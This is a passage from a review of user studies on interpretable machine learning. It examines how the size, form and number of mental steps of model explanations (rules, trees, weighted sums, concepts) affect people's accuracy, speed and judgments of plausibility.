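A later study, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), supports this. People predicted a model's output equally well with sparse explanations, which use few features, and with explanations chosen for their fidelity. Under time pressure, the sparse explanations were best. Length may therefore matter more to a nurse on a busy ward than to an auditor who has plenty of time.

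People made significantly more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, depending on the experiment. Verification also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation. Lage and colleagues think that participants first worked out the right answer themselves and then compared it with the proposed one. Changing the type of question often added more time than lengthening the explanation by eight lines.

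In the pilots, the position of the boxes on the screen, the colours, and whether the output came before or after the conditions also affected both time and accuracy. Whether "and" or "or" joined the terms made no significant difference, which gives some support to researchers who count the two alike.

Participants' ratings mostly followed their response times. On a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), each extra line added 0.05 points, and each extra chunk added 0.18 for medicine and 0.25 for food. Lage and colleagues warn that participants may have preferred quicker explanations because they were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people earn more per hour if they finish sooner.

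All these effects were similar for food and medicine, which Lage and colleagues take as a hint that general principles exist for designing explanations. But they had built the two domains to match, down to the logical structure of each question. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), an earlier paper Lage co-wrote, used real datasets and let people's responses during training help choose the model. It reports trends towards different proxies for interpretability on different datasets.

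### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied a weighted sum in a more familiar setting, apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their smaller model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. The larger model keeps these three numbers and adds weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost all the apartments in the experiments.

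The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups got a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. After practicing on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

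In this forward simulation test, people who could see the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. People who could see the eight-feature model were the worst on average, behind even those who saw no weights and had to rely on their experience from the practice round. Both results recurred in a second experiment with 750 new participants, in which all prices were a tenth as high, in line with typical American homes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that singled out the visible eight-feature model, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result recurred.

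In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model gave estimates closer to the prediction than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had memorised the value of a bathroom and a square foot.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. Participants' final estimates were about as far from the model's predictions with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one. In the first experiment, this was true even though people with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it.

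The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more sensitive measure called weight of advice. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew that there was a model, and revised them after seeing its predictions. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises the estimate to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

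Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model gives bathrooms such a large weight that it overprices small apartments with several of them. One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one. The team also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which both models predicted about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not, even though the weights show exactly where the mistake comes from.

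The proposed reason is information overload, where people busy with the weights don't notice that the apartment is odd. People who could simulate the model well may also have anchored on its inflated price, because they had just written it down as their guess. In the third experiment, where people first gave their own estimates, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and half the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with visible weights again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among those who did see it.

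These findings about mistakes have more to do with whether participants could see the weights than with how many weights there were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features on the detection of mistakes, and left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment. They also point out that the two models differed in more than size. The larger one had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which corrects for overlapping features but looks like an error. The smaller one ignored six facts that participants could see, so some may have thought it too crude. Other models with two and eight features might have given different results.

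### How many concepts in an image?

Explanations of image models can be very large. Some methods explain why a model classified a photograph as, say, a bedroom by giving a weight to each of many visible things, called concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one such explanation with 37 concepts. A bed counts 4.2 towards "bedroom", a coffee table counts 1.5 against it, and the sky counts 1.3 towards it. Existing methods at the time drew on vocabularies of 112 to 1,197 concepts.

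Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts people can handle. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each photograph. The software used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

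| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the highest score to the class the model predicted. The study used only photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would have given the right class, so every wrong class in these groups came from a mistake in recognising concepts.

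People took longer with more concepts and recognised a smaller share of them. Some of that decline may have occurred because the longer lists included concepts that were harder to spot than those in the shorter lists. The share of classes people predicted correctly hardly changed, and with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Quadrupling the number of concepts thus added nearly half a minute per image without measurably reducing how well people predicted the output. However, the software did all the arithmetic, and people who had to add up 32 weights themselves would probably have made more errors.

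Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound, beyond which explanations become much less useful. The recognition test can't support this, because nobody took it with more than 32 concepts. Their other evidence comes from asking participants which explanation they preferred, after showing them how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the model's actual output. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice with 33%, followed by eight with 28% and 32 with 21%, while only 6% chose 64. Participants were weighing simplicity against correctness for one set of explanations, and more of them might have chosen 64 concepts if the gain in correctness had been larger. However, people in the 32-concept group judged only five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

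*UFO* (2023), which presents a method for adjusting how understandable such explanations are, takes it as established that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32. It uses 16 in its main experiments. The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues doesn't establish such a limit, because 8, 16 and 32 were just the sizes they chose to test. People recognised concepts best with 8, liked 16 most, and predicted the output about equally well with all three.

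### Seven items, or four

Caps like these seem natural because psychologists have long described a limit on working memory, the information people keep in mind while they think. *Knowledge-based Conversational Search* (2019) cites George Miller's 1956 proposal that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two, and later research, notably by Nelson Cowan, that put the limit closer to four. Designers sometimes apply such a figure directly. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a system that finds the best item in a database by asking the user questions, each with at most seven attributes. Including more attributes would have reduced the number of questions, but the paper cites human cognitive limits to justify stopping at seven.

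Researchers cannot use either number to determine how many rules an explanation should have. Both are averages, and *Knowledge-based Conversational Search* notes the common criticism that a single number does not account for task difficulty or differences between people. It still defends the number as a reasonable average because many different procedures have produced similar results.

The items can also be of any size. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who knows the American agencies can remember the nine letters as three items, CIA, FBI and NSA, but someone who has never heard of the agencies has to remember nine. The number of items in an explanation therefore depends on the reader and cannot be counted from the text alone.

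This also helps explain the finding about names. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with everything else. "CIA" is a chunk for most Americans, but "windy", defined as checking the news or coughing, is not one for a reader who has just learned the definition. That reader has one more thing to remember or look up, so a new name could plausibly have the opposite effect to a familiar one.

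The main problem with a fixed limit, however, is that people don't need to memorise a text that stays on the screen. A reader of the loan list checks the first rule and, if it doesn't apply, can forget it and go on to the second. The reader only has to remember their place in the list or, with the point score, the running total. The same would be true of a list with a hundred rules, though it would take much longer. Lage and colleagues lengthened explanations from two lines to ten, past both Cowan's limit and Miller's, and found no measurable drop in accuracy.

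An explanation strains memory when the reader has to keep many intermediate results in mind at once, which can happen in a short explanation and be avoided in a long one. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) therefore proposes a more flexible limit, a "cognitive window", which depends on the group of readers, the number of rules and how complex the rules are to apply.

Memory limits should matter more when people can no longer see the explanation during the test, as in Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility. That would fit Bin Rawshan and colleagues' finding that accuracy dropped when they hid the decision tree, though hiding the weighted sum made little difference.

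## Do the form and the number of mental steps matter more than size?

Lage and colleagues varied the size of explanations but always used decision sets. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had earlier varied the form as well, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They gave business students credit-scoring models, which predict whether a borrower will repay, as decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules or oblique rules. The conditions in oblique rules compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold.

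### Tables, trees and rules

A decision table lists the conditions down the side and has one column for each combination of answers. This is the loan model as a table, with a dash where a condition makes no difference:

| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more missed payments | yes | no | no | no |
| Income at least $40,000 | – | yes | no | no |
| Debt under $5,000 | – | – | yes | no |
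| **Output** | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

Every applicant fits exactly one column, so the reader has no order to follow and no ties to break.

The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, according to a 2014 summary by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*. They were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case. The results gave only limited support to the idea that different tasks call for different forms.

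Greater size therefore reduced accuracy in this study, but did not measurably reduce it in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. The choice of participants may explain the difference. Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, while the business students had never used any of these forms.

Inexperience may also have favoured the tables. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* describes an experiment with DEX, a program that can display its knowledge as tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs or weights. People in that experiment rated trees as clearly easier to understand than the program's other ways of showing logical rules. Ratings can differ from performance, and the tables may not have looked alike in the two studies, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they give no reason to expect one form to be best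 everywhere.

### How far down the answer is

Even within one form, two explanations of the same size can require different amounts of work. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) uses trees that sort animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, insects and molluscs. In one tree with seven leaves, the first question is whether the animal gives milk. If it does, it is a mammal, so classifying a cow takes one step. Classifying a lizard as a reptile takes five, because the reader also has to ask about feathers, fins, a backbone and living in water.

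Piltaver and colleagues call this number the question depth, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf that the reader needs in order to answer. They varied it together with the number of leaves (3 to 11) and the branching factor, which is the number of branches at each question (2 to 4). The participants were 69 students, computing staff and data-mining researchers in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom completed the whole survey. It had four tasks with right and wrong answers:

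| Task | Example | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Which class does this animal belong to? | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | What would have to change for this fish to count as an amphibian? | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Does the tree agree that reptiles live in water and have no feathers? | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Which property is unusual for a mammal? | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

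(The time for "explain" includes extra mouse clicks, because participants had to enter an answer for each relevant feature.)

Question depth had the strongest effect. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and the branching factor constant. Participants took significantly longer on deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons and found them significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. The depth of the whole tree had little effect of its own. None of these properties clearly affected accuracy, but accuracy in the classification task was so close to 100% that differences would have been hard to detect.

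More branches at each question in the tree also slowed people down on the harder questions they had to answer. But to build these trees, Piltaver and colleagues had to combine features, for example merging "lives in water" and "breathes air" into one feature with three values, so the effect of branching can't be separated from the effect of reading combined features. When participants compared a tree with two branches per question to one with three, those with a clear preference were evenly split.

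The number of leaves was a much better predictor when people judged a whole tree. Participants rated 11 trees from very easy to very difficult to comprehend, and the average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.57 with the tree's depth and 0.17 with its branching factor. The number of leaves also mattered more in the discovery task, where participants had to scan most of the tree, than in the other tasks. It is therefore a reasonable proxy for the effort of looking over a small tree, but a poor one for the effort of looking up a single case.

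Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of where the cases end up. For a tree with n leaves, where leaf l has depth d and weight w, it is

c₁ = Σ w_l × d_l

If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, c₁ is the average number of questions per case. In the loan tree, 20% of applicants need one question, 40% need two and 40% need three, for an average of 2.2. The version that starts with the income question averages 2.4. By this measure, a tree can grow without becoming much harder to use if the new questions are far down the tree, where few cases reach them.

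The evidence for c₁ comes mainly from the answer times. With equal weights, its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74. A second measure, which adds up the branches at each question on the way to a leaf, reached 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by the share of cases. Neither did better than counting leaves.

How the tree was drawn and how the question was worded also mattered. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. They preferred a diagram to the same kind of tree printed as indented text by an average of 2.3 points, and a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.9 points. Using indented text therefore affected the ratings more than adding six leaves, although participants had by then spent most of an hour with the diagrams and were used to them. Adding "not" to a statement that participants had to check affected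 their performance more than the tree's depth, number of leaves or branching did.

Experience with trees helped too. In the discovery task, people with a doctorate in data mining got 89% of the answers right and students 64%. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about the best form from students alone.

### Counting the reader's steps

Question depth only applies to trees, but researchers can count the steps for a single case in any model a person could work through by hand. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) do this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* by running the model on one input and counting the arithmetic and logical operations. At each question in a tree, a computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and decides which branch to take. In their example tree, an input that passes through five questions takes 17 operations, and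 one that passes through ten takes 32.

Under such a count, a large tree can be easier to use than a small weighted sum. Suppose a lender has a tree with five questions on every path, and thus 31 questions and 32 leaves in total. Another lender uses only five weights and a constant, with all amounts of money in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt − 12 × missed payments + 1.5 × years in job + 0.7 × savings − 10

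This lender approves anyone with a score of zero or more. An applicant has an income of $30,000, a debt of $2,000, one missed payment, four years in her job and $10,000 in savings. Her score is

12 − 1.8 − 12 + 6 + 7 − 10 = 1.2

and she gets the loan. To work this out, the reader looks up five values, does five multiplications and five additions or subtractions, and compares the result with zero, which makes 16 steps. With the tree, the reader looks up five values and makes five comparisons, or 10 steps, and can ignore the other 26 questions. Even a tree with seven questions on every path, or 127 in total, would take only 14 steps.

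The advantage disappears if the reader wants to know something about the whole model. To check that having more savings never counts against an applicant, an auditor might have to inspect all 31 questions in the tree, but only one weight in the sum.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. The data were artificial, so nobody could use prior knowledge. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a weighted sum and a small neural network with three hidden units. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output without providing a new worksheet.

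| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Weighted sum | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns. On the changed case, people did no better than chance with the neural network.

Answer times increased with the number of operations, and some people spent over 30 minutes on the neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations for trees, but not for weighted sums or neural networks. Slack and colleagues point out that the counts for these two models covered a narrower range and did not overlap. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the neural network was harder because it had more steps or because of its form. The suggestion that people struggle beyond about 100 operations has the same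 weakness, because only neural networks required that many.

Part of the gap between trees and weighted sums may come from the worksheet. After adding up the total t, participants had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−t)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least zero, so they could have skipped the formula and checked whether t was negative. The number of operations therefore depends on how one writes the calculation, just as the number of rules depends on how one writes the model.

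A plain count also treats all operations as equally hard. In their computer simulation of readers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues assume that reading a number takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. At those rates, the applicant's five values and five thresholds in the tree would take about 10 seconds to read. The weighted sum would take about 31 seconds, including 20 for arithmetic.

Readers often avoid the arithmetic, however. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using weights. Some multiplied and added roughly, and left out features that contributed little. Others ignored the size of the weights and considered only each weight's sign and whether the feature's value looked high or low on the screen. The operation count measures the work needed for an exact answer, so it can far exceed the work people do.

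### When an explanation makes people worse

Readers who have to apply an explanation from memory must first learn it and then carry out its steps. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* combines these two demands in its idea of a cognitive window. It defines the effect of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who learned from examples with the explanation, minus the average accuracy of those who learned from the examples alone. An explanation is harmful if this difference is negative.

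An explanation within the window is short enough to absorb. The paper models learning as a search through possible programs and estimates the number of programs as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. The experiment had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so the formula comes to 32ⁿ. This gives about a thousand programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Because only n varies in this case, the limit is really a limit on the number of rules, but one that depends on the group of readers.

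The explanation must also take less mental effort to apply than solving the problem from the basic rules. The paper estimates this effort by adding up the symbols in every statement that comes up while the program runs. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square, and finding a single legal move takes 34 symbols. The paper predicts no benefit unless the learned program has a lower total than one containing only the rules for moving and recognising a win.

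The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A machine-learning system had learned how to win in one, two or three moves:

- **One move:** make the move that wins.
- **Two moves:** create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The opponent can block only one of them.
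- **Three moves:** create one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then reach a position that wins in two moves.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine examples, and then chose moves in the same 15 positions, rotated or mirrored. During training, everyone saw which moves were right, and half also got explanations in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were close to the average.

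The explanations helped with wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference for wins in one move. For wins in three moves, people did worse after receiving them (p = 0.005). These results fit the predictions. People could already see the one-move rule from the rules of the game. The three-move strategy takes seven rules to write out in full, and participants seemed unable to absorb that many.

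The case where the explanation did harm is evidence that size matters independently of the number of steps. The paper calculates that the three-move program takes less effort to apply than working from the basic rules, so effort doesn't explain the harm. A plausible reason is that people remembered only part of the strategy and applied that part wrongly, while those without an explanation relied on their own judgement.

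But the evidence for an exact limit is weak. The paper sets the limit at two rules for the Mechanical Turk participants and four for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe in writing after the same experiment. However, people can play by a rule they can't put into words. The seven-rule strategy exceeds both limits, but it would also exceed any other limit below seven. The student group had only nine people in the main analysis, two of them without explanations, and showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect either, perhaps because most adults already knew how to play.

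### Rules, weights and a mixture of both

When Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the tree, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset.

The better form depended on the dataset and on whether people could see the explanation. When they could see it, the tree was clearly better than weights on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). When they worked from memory, weights were clearly better than the tree on wine (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that a tree suited the mushroom data because the features' effects were less linear, and that the mushroom tree's slightly smaller size also helped.

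Weights may have held up better in memory because a reader can use them without remembering them exactly. Someone who recalls only that alcohol counts strongly in favour of a wine can still make a decent guess, but someone who forgets the second question in a tree, or mistakes its threshold, may take the wrong branch and never reach the right answer. One participant in the interviews remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

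A third group saw either the tree or the weights, chosen at random in each trial. Their accuracy also did not differ significantly between trials with and without an explanation. In the computer simulation fitted to their answers, these readers mostly followed the tree, even on wine, where judging by weights was slightly more accurate. The tree took an estimated 9.1 seconds per answer in the simulation and the weights 11.1, so people may have given up a little accuracy for speed.

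Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied size. The smaller explanations were trees of depth two or sums with three weights, and the larger ones were trees of depth three or sums with six weights. Size had no significant effect on accuracy, and they left it out of the rest of their analysis.

The result for trees is unsurprising, because going from a depth of two to three can raise the number of questions from three to seven but adds at most one question to the path for any case. The result for weights is more informative, because an exact calculation takes 10 steps with three weights and 19 with six. If people did all of these steps, they should have made more mistakes with six. The lack of a visible effect fits the interviews, in which people considered only the features that seemed important.

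The result doesn't show that size is unimportant in general. None of the trees had more than eight leaves, and the study had only about 28 people for each combination of dataset, form and size, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points. It also measured accuracy but not answer time, and Lage and colleagues found that longer explanations made people slower to answer. Slack and colleagues tested trees with a wider range of operation counts and found that accuracy fell as the count rose. But within the narrow range of sizes that Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested, the form and whether people could see the explanation changed accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of weights made no detectable difference.

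## Do people find shorter explanations more convincing?

Most of the experiments described so far tested what people could do with an explanation, rather than whether they accepted it. A common assumption is that people prefer short explanations. Molnar, in *Human-friendly Explanations*, recommends giving only one to three reasons, unless the reader needs all of them, for example to meet a legal requirement or find a fault in the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that longer explanations might be more convincing, all else being equal. They ran five experiments on what makes a rule plausible and collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people.

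### Pairs of rules

Participants saw two rules with the same output, typically a short one and a long one, and chose the more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Fürnkranz and colleagues selected pairs in which both rules covered a similar number of cases. In most pairs, the two rules were also about equally accurate, so there was little reason to prefer either as a predictor.

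The other rules concerned the quality of living in cities, traffic deaths by country, and film ratings. In all four subjects, most people can follow a rule but can't tell whether it is true, so participants had to rely on common sense. They lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and earned seven cents per judgment. Participants read that "plausible" meant reasonable, probable or likely to be true, and that they didn't have to check the facts. In an entry quiz, both rules in a pair had the same conditions in a different order, and people who preferred one of them too often could not take part.

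Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's tau, which compares judgments in pairs. A pair fits the pattern if the judgment with the greater difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule. Tau is the share of pairs that fit this pattern minus the share that go against it, so 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 would mean that 68.5% of pairs fit and 31.5% went against it.

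The first experiment had 1,002 judgments:

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | under 0.001 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and quality of living, and length made no visible difference for traffic and films. They did not prefer shorter rules in any subject. But the largest effect, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs, so a few odd rules could have strongly influenced it.

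### Misreading "and"

Some participants may have preferred long rules because they misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, "and" combines the two groups, but in a rule it means only the cases that belong to both. A reader who confuses these meanings will think that each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when the rule can only cover the same number or fewer.

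In the second experiment, another group judged the same pairs after a stricter quiz. Some of the new questions included a rule whose conditions could not all be true at once, and the correct answer was to prefer the other rule. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules about quality of living disappeared (tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03). For rules about mushrooms, tau fell from 0.37 to 0.28 but remained highly significant. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the change for quality of living is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01), but the change for mushrooms easily could be (p ≈ 0.3).

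Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference, but their quiz may have had other effects. In the quality-of-living task, 31% of people failed, up from 11%, and in the mushroom task 44% failed, up from 13%, so those who remained were probably more careful in general. The quiz also included explanations of the correct answers, which may have taught people to look for faults in long rules.

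### Accuracy counts, sample size doesn't

Participants in the third experiment were told how well each rule performed. A rule's support is the number of cases it covers, and its confidence is the share of those cases it predicts correctly. In one pair, the short rule predicts bad ratings for films in English. It covers 995 films and predicts 518 correctly, a confidence of 52%. The long rule adds the condition that the film came out in 2010. It covers 55 films and predicts 29 correctly, a confidence of 53%.

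The difference of one percentage point is within the margin of error, which is about 13 points either way for 55 films and 3 points for 995. A careful reader would therefore trust the figure for the short rule more. But participants favoured rules with higher confidence (tau = 0.24), and their preferences did not correlate significantly with support (−0.08). A separate group that judged the same 32 pairs without these figures showed no preference for rules with higher confidence.

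People tend to judge a rule by its stated accuracy and overlook how few cases that figure is based on, which psychologists call insensitivity to sample size. This gives long rules an advantage whenever readers see accuracy figures, because extra conditions let a rule fit the data more closely while covering fewer cases. A program that prints each rule's accuracy could therefore make its longest and least reliable rules look the most convincing.

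### Linda and the elephant

People can also find a detailed statement more probable than a vague one when logic rules this out. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so

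P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical example. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller in general. Similarly, a long list of properties might match people's idea of a poisonous mushroom better than a single property does.

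A preference for longer rules isn't necessarily a fallacy, even if it comes from the same habit of thought as the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to the statement about Linda can't make it more likely to be true, but adding a condition to a rule can, because the rule then covers fewer cases. If every mushroom with a silky stalk is poisonous, then so is every mushroom with a silky stalk and a white veil, so it is correct to consider the longer rule at least as likely to be true. Where neither rule contains the other, as in the pair about anise, logic alone doesn't determine which is more likely.

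Another possible reason is that long and short rules serve different purposes. A discriminative rule, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant", separates one class from the others as quickly as possible. A characteristic rule describes what members of the class have in common, such as "an elephant is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk". The short rule is enough to find the elephant in a zoo, but somebody who had never seen one would learn little from it. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that characteristic rules are often easier to interpret for this reason, even though they take longer to read. For example, a company trying to understand its customers may want a full profile of each group, not just the one fact that sets it apart.

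The two kinds of rule also have different measures of confidence, which Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, write as

confidence of a discriminative rule = P(class | conditions)

confidence of a characteristic rule = P(conditions | class)

In the mushroom data, every mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, so the discriminative confidence of the rule "odour is foul" is 100%. But only 2,160 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms smell foul, so the rule's characteristic confidence is 55%. The five-condition rule that opens the longer mushroom list has almost the same figures, 100% and 56%. It covers about as many poisonous mushrooms as the short rule but lists more of their features.

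Alkhatib and colleagues built a method that explains a model with characteristic rules. On 20 datasets, it matched the fidelity of another method, Anchors, with far fewer rules, but they did not test it on people. Their method also discards some of the detail that is supposed to make characteristic rules attractive. If one rule's conditions are a subset of another's, the method deletes the longer rule when the shorter one has higher confidence. Confidence here is P(conditions | class), which adding a condition can never raise and usually lowers, so the method nearly always deletes the longer rule.

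### One good condition may be enough

A long rule also has more chances to include a condition that impresses the reader. In their fourth experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people how relevant individual properties and conditions were, and compared the answers with people's earlier preferences between rules. For rules about quality of living, people tended to prefer the rule with more relevant conditions, whether relevance was averaged across the rule's conditions (tau = 0.29) or taken from its most relevant condition alone (tau = 0.31).

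For mushrooms, people preferred the rule that contained the single most relevant property (0.27), but slightly disliked rules with a high average relevance (−0.11). Apparently, people accept several less relevant conditions in a rule if one of them seems important. The mushroom figures come from only 31 people, who rated ten properties. For traffic, relevance had no visible effect. Many of the traffic rules were about groups of countries, such as Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries. Belonging to such a group may correlate with safe roads but hardly causes them.

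Familiar conditions might also be more convincing, since people often favour things they recognise. The fifth experiment used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, and found that this had no significant effect on preferences. This is weak evidence against the idea, because participants may not have known the subject of an article with many links.

### Doctors who wanted more reasons

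Participants in these experiments knew little about the subjects and had nothing at stake. Some doctors, who have both knowledge and responsibility, have objected to short explanations. Kononenko (1993) reported that physicians preferred explanations from naive Bayes to those from methods that learn rules or trees. Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the physicians rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short.

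A later overview, Kononenko's *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, shows what the longer explanations looked like. One patient had broken the neck of the thigh bone, and the model, a variant of naive Bayes that also considers some features together, correctly predicted a recovery without complications. The explanation had 15 lines, each with a number of bits for or against the prediction. One bit in favour doubles the probability, and one bit against halves it. For example, the patient's state of health before the injury counted 0.52 bits in favour, and preventive antibiotics 0.32 bits against. The lines add up to 0.98 bits in favour, which nearly doubles the initial probability of this outcome.

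Physicians told Kononenko that they also reach a diagnosis by summing up the evidence for and against it. The decision trees, by contrast, had been pruned, meaning that many branches were removed to make the trees work better on new cases. The remaining paths contained only a few features, and many physicians felt that they described the diagnoses very poorly. A doctor who reads a rule with two conditions can't tell whether the patient's other test results were evaluated and turned out to be unimportant, or were never used.

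But the explanations the physicians compared differed in form (weights or rules) as well as length, so some physicians may have liked the form and not the length. Kononenko's ratings also distinguish understanding a model from being satisfied with its reasons. Two of the three tree methods got "very good" for transparency, meaning that a physician can analyse and understand what the model has learned, but only "good" for explaining decisions about new patients. Naive Bayes got "good" for transparency and "very good" for explaining decisions.

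### One disease or two

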